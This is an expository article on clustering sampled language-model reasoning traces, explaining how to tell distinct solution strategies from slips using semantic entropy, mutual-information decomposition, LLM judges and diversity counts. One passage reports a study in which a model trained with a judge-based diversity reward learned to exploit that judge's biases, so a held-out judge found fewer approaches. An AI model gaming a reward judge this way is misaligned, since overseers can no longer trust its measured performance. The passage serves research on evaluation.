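# Clustering sampled reasoning traces to tell distinct solution strategies from noise

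## Why repeated reasoning traces disagree, and what clustering can show

Clustering of reasoning traces is a family of methods for finding out why a language model gives different answers when asked the same question several times. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each sampled run produces one trace, and a cluster is a group of traces, or of steps from traces, that a procedure treats as alike. If twelve of twenty traces end on one answer and eight on another, the model may have two strategies that lead to different answers, or it may have one strategy and make mistakes in eight cases. The tally of answers is the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires examining the traces.

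### Sampling and the majority vote

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which in principle gives the same trace on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

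The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the next word at T = 1 is "glue" with probability 0.8 and "subtract" with probability 0.2, the probability of "glue" rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single draw near the start can change the rest of the trace.

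Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put this randomness to use. They sampled 40 traces per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and kept the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the a that maximises the number of traces i with aᵢ = a

This is called majority voting, or self-consistency. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The method assumes that different sound lines of reasoning should reach the same answer, while faulty ones should scatter across many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range of temperatures and notes that the correct answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are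 spread thinly enough. Wrong answers do not scatter, though, when many traces share one faulty approach.

Wang and colleagues formally treat the trace as a latent variable that the model generates on the way to an answer. The vote sums over the traces, discarding the information about them that clustering keeps.

### Four ways for two traces to differ

A small counting problem illustrates the distinct strategies that clustering should preserve. Six people, including Ann and Ben, sit at a round table. How many ways can they sit if Ann and Ben must be neighbours?

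One trace treats Ann and Ben as a single block, counts 4! = 24 ways to arrange the resulting five units around the circle, and doubles this to 48 because the pair can sit in either order. Another trace writes the same calculation as (5 − 1)! × 2!, with longer explanations and different symbols, and also gets 48. The difference between them is surface variation, a change in wording, notation or layout that leaves the approach and results the same.

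A third trace glues the pair together in the same way but miscalculates 4! as 20 and gives a final answer of 40. This is a slip, a local error in carrying out an otherwise unchanged approach.

A fourth trace counts all 5! = 120 circular seatings and subtracts the 72 in which Ann and Ben sit apart, which gives 48 without treating the pair as a single unit. A fifth assumes that the chairs are numbered, so moving everyone one chair to the left makes a new seating. Each of the 48 arrangements then counts six times, and the answer is 288. This trace contains no error but is based on a different interpretation of the question.

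The approach of a trace is its solution strategy, which consists of the tools it uses, its set-up of the problem and its interpretation of the question. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria for correct solutions: tools, set-up and viewpoint. Interpretation also matters when the traces include wrong or rival answers. It is worth tracking separately because a slip calls for checking the arithmetic, while a rival interpretation calls for asking the person who posed the question what they meant.

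The final answers don't reliably show which of these has happened. Two sound approaches to the same reading should give the same answer, so the answers can hide a difference in approach. An error can also make a trace's answer match those from a different reading. For example, a trace that assumes numbered chairs but leaves out the multiplication by six also ends on 48, so it counts towards the majority in a vote.

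### What semantic entropy measures

Research on uncertainty in language models already has a standard measure of how much a set of answers disagrees. It is entropy. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when all the answers agree and, with logarithms to base 2, one bit when two answers are equally common. Free text causes a difficulty, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings and the same answer, an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*.

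*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) deals with this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. It adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy over the groups, called the semantic entropy. In the paper's example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the strings is 0.94 (in natural logarithms). Merging the two versions of Paris lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's low uncertainty.

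Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs only counts, where the probability of a group is the share of sampled answers that fall into it. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. They found that semantic entropy can help flag wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping by meaning.

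Semantic entropy doesn't show why answers disagree, because its formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Twelve answers of 48 and eight of 288 give 0.97 bits whether the model switches between two readings of the question or uses one reading and repeatedly omits a factor of six. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not separate uncertainty in the question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, and that it misses errors a model makes consistently. Liang and colleagues give an example of such an error in which a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agree, so the semantic entropy is low, but are all wrong.

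McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based version of semantic entropy is too low at the usual sample sizes because the samples miss some meanings. Under a simple model of how common each meaning is, they expect ten samples to miss at least one when there are more than four. Samples of reasoning traces can miss solution strategies in the same way. If a model uses a strategy in 5% of runs, twenty traces have a 36% chance of missing it.

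### From traces to clusters

Grouping traces uses the same methods as grouping answers but involves more choices, starting with what to group. Whole traces are hard to compare because long texts agree only in part. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies written by GPT-4, where one run would describe a person's family at the point where another described the profession. Comparing the passages would have measured uncertainty about the order of the facts, so they split the biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and tested each claim separately. In a maths trace, the smaller units are the step, the claim (a single statement that the reasoning relies on) and the intermediate result (a value or equation computed on the way). Small units help locate where two traces diverge, but they are worse at showing a strategy, which usually spans many steps.

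Another approach is to summarize each trace before comparing it. In *FlowBalance*, Huang, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) did this to check whether their training method left a model with more varied strategies. They had GPT-5.5 summarize 1,440 complete traces on 30 competition problems, recording each trace's main strategy, central mathematical representation and tools, along with a short outline. The instructions forbade it to repair faulty reasoning or substitute a cleaner method. A summary that corrected a bad argument would remove evidence of how the traces disagree.

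The next choice is how to decide that two units are alike, and there are three common ways.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place similar texts close together. Comparing two embeddings takes little compute and gives a graded similarity score. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) attaches the question to each answer before embedding it, because an answer like "London" is ambiguous on its own. With reasoning traces, shared vocabulary can hide differences in approach. Two traces on the seating problem will both mention tables, factorials, Ann and Ben, even if they solve it in different ways.

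Entailment is stricter. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts count as equivalent when each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked their automatic entailment test against 300 hand-labelled short answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives pairs of correct descriptions, for instance of ice being heated, that fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order. Each such failure splits a cluster, and *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this makes the entropy too high. Two full traces will hardly ever entail each other sentence by sentence, so the method suits single claims much better.

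The third way is to ask an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two texts match in meaning or method. Its advantage is that it can apply a stated definition. The instructions in *FlowBalance* tell the judge to count solutions that differ only in variable names, arithmetic detail or the order of equivalent calculations as the same strategy, but to count coordinate and synthetic geometry as different strategies. Checking how faithfully a judge applies such a definition requires comparing its decisions with people's.

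Pairwise similarities still have to be turned into clusters. The entailment methods go through the answers one by one, compare each with a single member of every existing cluster, and open a new cluster when nothing matches. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real similarity judgements do not guarantee this, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Raveendran and colleagues try different numbers of clusters, each built around an actual answer, and reject any division that contains a loose cluster. Other procedures join everything within a fixed radius. Huang and colleagues give the judge all 16 summaries for a problem at once and have it group them.

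These settings can matter as much as the choice of method. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort model answers to 131 questions by meaning, then scored how closely several procedures matched that sorting, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. On questions whose answers had more than one meaning, entailment scored 0.72 with a language model as the tester and 0.64 with a smaller specialised classifier. Embeddings grouped by radius scored 0.71 at a radius of 0.05 but only 0.27 at a radius of 0.15.

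The clusters still need to be validated. Geometric checks need no labels. The silhouette score, for example, measures how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. But these checks only test whether the groups are compact and well separated in the chosen space, and traces could form such groups by length. Human labels test whether the groups capture the intended distinction, which depends on the purpose of the clustering. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. The procedure put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer, though for some questions it would have been right to separate them.

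### How much of a split the approach accounts for

Once the traces are clustered, we can answer the question about the twelve and the eight by calculation. Suppose twenty traces on the seating problem use two approaches. Approach A treats rotations as the same seating, and approach B assumes numbered chairs.

| | Answer 48 | Answer 288 | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Approach B | 1 | 7 | 8 |
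| All traces | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The entropy of the answers divides exactly into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; approach) + H(answer | approach)

The term I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a trace's approach reduces the uncertainty about its answer. It measures between-approach disagreement. The last term is the entropy that remains inside each approach, averaged with the number of traces as weights, and it measures within-approach disagreement. For the table, in bits:

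- H(answer) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971
- inside approach A, an 11–1 split gives 0.414
- inside approach B, a 1–7 split gives 0.544
- H(answer | approach) = 0.6 × 0.414 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.466
- I(answer; approach) = 0.971 − 0.466, or about 0.51

So the approach accounts for about 0.51 of 0.97 bits, a little over half. The rest comes from just two traces, one in A that counted numbered seatings but failed to divide by six, and one in B that failed to multiply. In the other eighteen, the approach predicts the answer. Rare exceptions add a lot of entropy, so the bits can understate how well the approach predicts the answer, and it is sensible to read the table alongside them.

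The same twenty traces can also be clustered by counting method, with ten that glue the pair together and ten that subtract. If each group splits 6–4 on the answer, the mutual information between method and answer is zero, and all 0.97 bits of disagreement are within the clusters. The two methods are real approaches, but they are unrelated to this split. Within-approach disagreement is whatever a given clustering leaves unexplained, which includes slips and any difference of approach that the clustering missed. Someone who had looked only at the method would therefore have been wrong to blame the whole disagreement on slips.

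We also need to rule out chance. Of the 125,970 ways to choose which twelve of the twenty traces carry the label A, only 97 produce a table at least as lopsided as this one, so Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.0008. This p-value is valid only if the clustering was fixed in advance, not if it was the best of several tried. Random labels with the same group sizes would account for about 0.04 bits on average. This baseline rises quickly with the number of clusters. Dividing the twenty traces at random into ten pairs would account for 0.47 bits on average, nearly as much as the real division. Putting every trace in its own cluster gives the maximum mutual information but explains nothing. A large mutual information therefore means little until it is compared with the value from shuffled labels.

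Even a solid result shows only an association between approach and answer. The model might already be likely to answer 288 before it writes anything, and use numbered chairs to reach that answer. One test is to hold the opening of a trace fixed and resample the rest. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes drawing 16 continuations this way and computing the entropy of their answers, an estimate that is biased when there are few continuations. For the seating problem, one would cut the traces just after they settle on numbered chairs and count how many continuations still end on 288. This would narrow the explanation but not settle it, because an opening contains more than the choice of approach.

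Readings allow a more direct experiment, because the experimenter can write the reading into the question instead of inferring it from the model's output. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for questions like "Who is the president of this country?" The method generates clarifications that each resolve the ambiguity in one way, collects answers under every clarification, and applies the same decomposition with clarifications in place of approaches. The drawback is that the total entropy is now that of a mixture of clarified questions, which need not match how the model splits on the original question.

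### Two conditions for the test to mean anything

The decomposition returns a number for any grouping, even one that has the answers built into it. Two conditions guard against using such a grouping.

The clustering must not have access to the final answer. If a judge reads "so there are 288 ways" at the end of some traces and "48 ways" at the end of others, it may sort them by answer, and the clusters would then account for the full 0.97 bits regardless of the reasoning. Deleting the last line helps, but the line before it may well contain "48 × 6". *Learning How to Cube* (2026) masks all numbers before clustering, which prevents this but also removes any intermediate results that might have distinguished the approaches.

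Information about correctness can also leak into the clusters in subtler ways. *FlowBalance* gives its clustering judge anonymous summaries in random order, without correctness labels, and the judge groups failed attempts by the strategy they attempted. But the summaries include a field for the failure mode of an incorrect response, which reveals which attempts failed unless it is removed first. This matters less for Huang and colleagues, who measure variety only among correct traces, than it would for a study of why answers split. Tuning can also introduce a leak. Raveendran and colleagues choose their clustering thresholds by how well the resulting entropy predicts wrong answers, which is reasonable for an error detector. But if thresholds were chosen by how well trace clusters line up with the answers, that alignment would be worthless as evidence.

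The other condition is that a cluster must be able to contain traces with different answers. A procedure that hides every answer from the judge still violates this condition if it first sorts the traces by answer and then looks for approaches within each group. Every cluster then contains a single answer, so H(answer | approach) is zero by construction and the clustering cannot reveal any slips. In the seating example, the trace that omits the multiplication by six would be grouped with the other traces that answer 48 and described as another way of getting 48.

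Traces sometimes reach the same answer through different reasoning, or different answers through nearly identical reasoning. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) examined both cases among language-model agents that gave rationales for the labels they assigned from a codebook. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) used models to generate explanations for students' wrong answers, and kept only those that seemed realistic and led to the observed mistake. Of 1,848 questions, 52.6% retained at least two distinct routes to the same wrong answer. Because the pipeline was designed to find varied explanations, this figure shows that multiple routes are possible but is little guide to how often ordinary sampling would produce them.

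*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about readings of a question. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may get the same answer whether height is measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that differ only in wording. Inferring the readings from the answers would miss the ambiguity in the first case and invent one in the second. The paper's method instead groups the clarifications directly, without generating answers. It detects ambiguous questions slightly better than answer-based methods (63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing) and with much less computation. Missing the ambiguity in the tallest-building question doesn't matter if the aim is to explain why answers differ, because both readings lead to the same answer and the mutual information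 is correctly zero. But this means that low mutual information isn't evidence that the model interprets the problem in only one way.

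## Maths solutions judged by people: same approach or different approach

Separating disagreement between approaches from disagreement within them assumes that someone can sort traces by approach. If careful readers often disagree about whether two solutions take the same approach, the separation means little, however the clusters were produced. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare pairs of correct solutions to maths problems. They then used those judgements to check several similarity measures and an LLM judge.

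### Where one approach ends and another begins

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- mathematical tools, meaning the techniques a solution uses (algebra or geometry, for instance)
- structural definitions, meaning how it sets the problem up (defining an auxiliary function, say, or substituting directly)
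- representational viewpoint, meaning the perspective it takes (such as geometry with or without coordinates)

Surface variation doesn't count.

Some pairs of solutions are easy to judge. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that use the quadratic formula take the same approach, even if one writes out √(25 − 24) and the other goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. Factoring the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different approach.

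A triangle problem from Lee and colleagues is harder to sort. The sides are AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the task is to find the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C and meets AB at D. Six of 32 solutions sampled from a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, were correct. All six begin by working out that D divides AB into AD = 5 and DB = 4. One then applies Stewart's theorem, which relates the length of a line from a corner of a triangle to the two pieces of the opposite side:

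9(CD² + 5 × 4) = 15² × 4 + 12² × 5, so CD² = 160

Four others use a ready-made formula for the length of an angle bisector:

CD² = 15 × 12 × (1 − 9²/(15 + 12)²) = 160

The set-up and viewpoint are the same, so the decision depends on the tools. The bisector formula and Stewart's theorem are different theorems by name, but the formula is the special case of Stewart's theorem in which the line bisects the angle. So it's also fair to say that both kinds of solution use the same tool and that four solutions quote the finished result. The sixth solution applies the law of cosines twice, which is how textbooks usually prove Stewart's theorem. Whether these differences count depends on how one reads the word "meaningfully" in the definition.

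The annotators and the LLM judge applied slightly different standards to such cases. The annotators had to use their own judgement, but Lee and colleagues instructed the LLM judge to merge solutions when in doubt, and usually to do so if one sentence could explain why both work. This rule favours grouping Stewart's theorem with the bisector formula.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define a strategy differently, by the decisive step in its reasoning, and they sorted published human solutions to competition problems into families on that basis. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One solver might notice that every tower corresponds to exactly one ordering of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another might split the count by the colour of the leftover cube, which gives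 280 + 420 + 560, and this solution belongs to a separate family. GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that use too many of some colour. Yang and colleagues classify this as splitting into cases, because they treat counting the complement by cases as equivalent in their notes. Under the other definition it could easily count as a different tool, and subtraction was treated as a separate approach in the seating example above.

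On another problem the same taxonomy is much finer. It separates two ways of extending a solution modulo 17 to a solution modulo 17², one by binomial expansion and one by Hensel's lemma, although the lemma rests on the same expansion. Yang and colleagues define their families problem by problem, so the number of approaches counted for any problem depends on how finely someone chose to divide its solutions.

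### How often people agree

For the human study, Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and made four pairs of solutions for each. The solutions came from three open models, and the researchers kept only those with sound reasoning and a correct answer. They then labelled the solutions themselves and kept a problem only if one model's output supplied two same-approach pairs and two different-approach pairs. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged the pairs without seeing these labels, two people to a pair. The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), and the researchers decided the other 16.

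Two people guessing would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is roughly 0.6 if the annotators judged about half the pairs to be the same approach. That is decent agreement, but annotators agreed much more often in intermediate algebra (91% of pairs) than in geometry and in counting and probability (67%). Together with the overall figure, these percentages imply that about 44 of the pairs were algebra and that 12 of the 16 disagreements came from the other 36. The seating problem is a counting problem, so it falls in one of the subjects where people agreed least.

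Agreement may well be lower on randomly chosen pairs, because the researchers picked pairs they could label themselves, from problems already known to have several workable approaches.

### Why wording is a poor guide

The easiest way to compare two solutions is by their text. Lee and colleagues first tested two text measures against the human labels. Bigram distance is based on how many two-word sequences the solutions share, and cosine distance compares their embeddings. Both measures sometimes rated solutions with the same approach as far apart and solutions with different approaches as close. In one case, they placed two solutions based on the discriminant further apart than two solutions with different mechanisms but similar notation.

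One cause is the shared vocabulary mentioned earlier, since solutions to the same problem restate its conditions and format the answer similarly. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap by taking each word of a solution, finding what share of the correct solutions to that problem contained it, and averaging the results. The median across problems was 61.2%. The average counts every "the" and equals sign, so it doesn't show how much mathematical content the solutions share. Still, on problems with more overlap than the median, both measures were much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

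Paraphrase causes the opposite error. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Even these light rewrites pushed same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs. Changing the whole presentation as well added little further distance. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the different-approach pairs kept their original wording, and rewriting them would presumably have moved them apart too. But sampled traces naturally vary in wording, so no distance threshold reliably indicates a new approach.

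A larger test covered five measures: the two above; Self-BLEU, which scores word overlap across a set of solutions; the share of distinct equations in a set; and Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), which uses a language model to break each solution into steps and compares the steps' embeddings. Each comparison used two sets of four solutions, and a measure was right if it gave the higher score to the set with more approaches according to the LLM judge's labels. Guessing would be right half the time.

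| Tier | Less varied set | More varied set | Different-approach pairs in each set, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 approach | 2 approaches | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 approaches | 3 approaches | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 3 approaches | 4 approaches | 5 and 6 |

The measures did well in Tier 1, but their accuracy fell substantially in Tiers 2 and 3 for solutions from all three models. The same happened with harder olympiad problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that these measures can tell one approach from several but can't detect one more approach in a set that is already varied.

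Part of the fall comes from the design of the test. Moving from the less varied set to the more varied one changes four of the six pairs in Tier 1 but only one in the other tiers (last column). A measure that averages noisy distances over pairs would therefore do worse in the higher tiers even if it recognised a different approach equally well in every tier.

Comparing single pairs avoids this problem. In that comparison, bigram distance, embedding distance and RPD did about as well as in Tier 1, which suggests that they carry some information about approach. Embedding distance was the weakest for all three models. RPD is more complex than bigram distance, which counts word pairs, but did no better.

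This weakness matters when a measure is used as a training target. The DIVER training method gives a model extra reward for correct solutions that differ from one another in text or equations. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the gain in DIVER's text-based score came from greater variety among solutions that shared an approach.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

The alternative is to have a language model do the sorting. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which clusters the solutions to a problem in batches of up to eight, then clusters one representative from each group. Every solution takes the label of its representative, so later clustering cannot undo a wrong merge in the first round. In early trials, the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or an added verification step, so the researchers added the rule about merging. They developed the prompt on separate examples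 and kept the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final check.

The judge matched the human label on 68 of 80 pairs (85%). The two annotators agreed with each other on 64 of the 80 pairs, and the judge matched 62 of these. That leaves about 6 matches among the 16 contested pairs. Random guessing would match 8 on average, and 6 or fewer about 23% of the time, so there is no sign that the judge does better than chance on the pairs people find hard.

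The judge matched the settled label on 85% of the pairs, a little less often than the average annotator, who matched it on 90%. The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, and on each of the other 16, exactly one of them had given the label that the authors chose. The average annotator therefore matched the settled label on 64 + 8 = 72 pairs. This figure is somewhat inflated, since the annotators' own answers make up most of the reference. Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% as comparable to the 80% agreement between annotators, which would put the judge a little above a typical person, but that 80% measures how often the annotators matched each other rather than the settled label.

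A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85% overall, but with a different split between clear and contested pairs. It matched 57 of the 64 clear pairs, which implies about 11 of the 16 contested ones. The samples are too small to show which judge is better, but they do show that two judges with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes.

The disagreement persists with more recent models. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna summarised the final approach of each attempt in one or two sentences, and GPT-6.1 Sol grouped the summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 then grouped the same summaries, and the average adjusted Rand index between the two sets of clusters was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. This figure doesn't reflect any errors in the summaries, since both models used the same ones. It also measures agreement between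 models, not agreement with people.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each assign 924 model-written solutions to strategy families. The two models chose the same family for 85.4% of the solutions. People then coded a sample of 261 solutions on which the models had agreed, and chose the same family as the models for 84.7% of them.

One of their worked examples looks like such a case. The problem asks for the area where two triangles inside a regular hexagon overlap. One family of human solutions cuts the overlap into simple pieces, and another first distorts the figure with an affine map, which preserves ratios of areas. A solution by GPT-5.4 cuts the overlap into a central triangle and three equal side triangles. The description of the simple-pieces family explicitly lists this division, but both AI coders and the final coding put the solution in the affine family, although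 it uses no affine map.

### Counting approaches and missing the rare ones

Given clusters, one can count how many approaches a model uses. The raw count grows with the number of samples, so Lee and colleagues use cov@N, the expected number of different approaches among N correct solutions. Suppose a judge has clustered M correct solutions, and cluster i contains nᵢ of them. A random selection of N solutions misses that cluster if all N come from the other M − nᵢ. Adding up the chances of not missing each cluster gives

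cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose a model gives 20 correct solutions to the seating problem, of which 14 glue Ann and Ben together, 5 subtract the seatings that keep them apart, and 1 seats Ann first and then chooses a side for Ben. With N = 10, the three clusters contribute 1, 0.98 and 0.50, so cov@10 is 2.48. The last cluster contributes 0.50 because half of all selections of 10 solutions leave out its only solution. The measure therefore depends on how evenly a model spreads its solutions across approaches, as well as on how many approaches it has.

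Measured diversity is low. Lee and colleagues chose problems with at least three workable approaches. With N = 16, they found an average of 2.30 approaches per problem for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. Yeo and colleagues counted an average of 1.86 strategies among 32 correct solutions from another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Huang and colleagues measured Simpson diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen correct traces follow different strategies. In a single training run, with a language model judging the traces, it was about 10% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22% after their own method.

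With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, cov@16 also fell after ordinary training, from 2.13 to 1.79. But Lee and colleagues also trained models with three methods meant to preserve variety, and the ranking of the trained models depended on the judge. The version of DIVER that rewards distinct equations scored highest of the four trained models under GPT-5.2 (1.88) and lowest under Claude (1.71), so a change of judge can evidently reverse differences of this size.

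Low counts may also mean that the sample was too small. If a model uses an approach in a fraction p of its traces, the chance that n independent traces all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 20, the chance of missing the approach is the 36% mentioned earlier. A 95% chance of seeing such an approach at least once requires 59 traces. An approach used in 1% of traces is more likely than not to be absent from a sample of 64.

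For cov@N, the relevant p is an approach's share of correct solutions, which can be far below its share of attempts. Suppose a model tries one approach in 20% of its traces and succeeds with it 10% of the time, while its other traces succeed 60% of the time. The approach then accounts for 0.02 of 0.50, or 4% of the correct solutions. A count limited to correct solutions is therefore likely to miss an approach that usually fails, even though such an approach could explain a wrong answer.

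### Turning the judge's clusters into a reward

Training a model to score well with a judge is a harsher test of that judge. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an added reward for correct solutions in small clusters. In the main version, a solution in a cluster of n received 1/√n. Using GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much, so a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did the clustering. They kept GPT-5.2 out of the training and used it as an independent check.

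| cov@16 of Qwen2.5-3B | Judge used in training | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained with the added cluster reward | 1.66 | 1.43 |

The number of approaches fell by 18% from its starting value when counted by the judge that supplied the reward, and by 38% when counted by the held-out judge. The held-out count fell further than it did in training without a reward for variety. Two other reward formulas also left the held-out count below that of ordinary training. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learned to write solutions that only the judge supplying the reward would classify as different approaches.

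The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which suggests that they came from a consistent bias rather than random error. More samples would not average out such a bias. This result comes from one small model. It also assumes that GPT-5.2's count is accurate on text from a model trained to satisfy a different judge, but people had checked GPT-5.2 only on solutions from ordinary base models. A judge is much less likely to be misled when sorting ordinary samples, because the models that wrote them were not trained to exploit its mistakes.

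Hu and colleagues reported success with nearly the same idea. They gave more weight to correct solutions in small clusters and used a larger model from the same family as the judge. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, a US competition for strong school students. The chance that at least one of k samples was correct, averaged over k up to 64, was 0.160 with their method and 0.116 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

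This doesn't contradict the other result, because solving more problems and using more approaches are different outcomes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts also held steady or rose while the number of approaches fell. Hu and colleagues examined approaches directly on 20 AIME problems by matching correct solutions to known human methods. Their trained model covered more methods than the original on 4 problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem it found all five known methods, while the original found two. But even if neither model were really ahead, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance of the trained model winning on all four problems where they differed. The comparison was also with the model before any reinforcement learning, not with one trained in the ordinary way.

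### Checking against published human solutions

Clustering a model's own output can't reveal an approach the model never takes. Finding those approaches requires an outside list, which Yang and colleagues compiled from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people post solutions to competition problems. Their 80 problems come from AIME and from the AMC, the easier competitions that lead to it. The posted solutions fell into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem.

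Two pairs of coders worked independently on 30 of the problems and agreed 93.3% of the time (kappa 0.865). This figure isn't comparable with the 80% agreement for judging pairs, because the researchers first matched up the coders' differing labels, then checked whether both coders had recorded each family as present.

They asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem by as many distinct strategies as possible, in a single response.

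| Model | Distinct valid strategies | Human families found, out of 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 (69%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 152 | 128 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 (46%) |

When asked for just one solution, the same models answered between 95% and 100% of the problems correctly, so finding an answer was much easier for them than finding the different approaches to it. Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 families. The share they found was highest in algebra (97%) and lowest in geometry (72%).

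The models also produced 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human list. One problem asks for the chance that a player who moves one step left or right on each of eight coin tosses ever reaches +4. The posted solutions all count the successful sequences. Gemini instead used the reflection principle, which pairs each path that reaches +4 but ends below it with one that ends above it. This gives 2 × (1 + 8) + 28 = 46 successful sequences out of 256. The reflection principle is a classic tool in probability, and it counts as novel here only because nobody had posted it for this problem.

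Repeating the request helped, with diminishing returns. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 human families, DeepSeek produced 28 families in one run, 36 after two and 38 after three. The best model, Gemini, reached 39. A single response evidently misses families that the same model can produce, much as a small sample of traces misses rare approaches.

The comparison disadvantages the models by setting one system against the pooled work of many people, but it also favours them because the solutions have long been online and the models may have trained on them. It also differs from repeated sampling, since a model asked for several strategies will list ones that it might almost never choose when simply asked to solve the problem. The list therefore shows which strategies a model can produce, but a split in its answers can only be explained by the strategies it tends to use, which appear as clusters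 in a set of sampled traces.

### Correct solutions have no disagreement to explain

The study by Lee and colleagues is good evidence that people, and to a lesser degree language models, can sort solutions by approach. But every pair that people judged consists of two correct solutions to the same problem, so both end on the same answer. Because the entropy of the answers is zero, the study can't show whether different approaches make a model's answers disagree.

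Selecting solutions by final answer doesn't remove errors in reasoning either. In the triangle problem, two of the six solutions with the correct answer place the right angle at A instead of B, which doesn't affect the result because the bisector formula doesn't use that angle. The researchers screened out faulty reasoning by hand for the human study, but in their larger analyses they checked only the final answer.

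Including wrong solutions makes the sorting harder, because a judge has to decide which approach a failed attempt was following, and some attempts switch approaches halfway. Yeo and colleagues handle this by telling the summariser to describe only the approach behind the final answer, which leaves out any approach tried earlier. Yang and colleagues record the strategy, the validity of the reasoning and the correctness of the result separately. A table of approaches against answers requires this separation, but Yang and colleagues give final strategy labels only to valid solutions.

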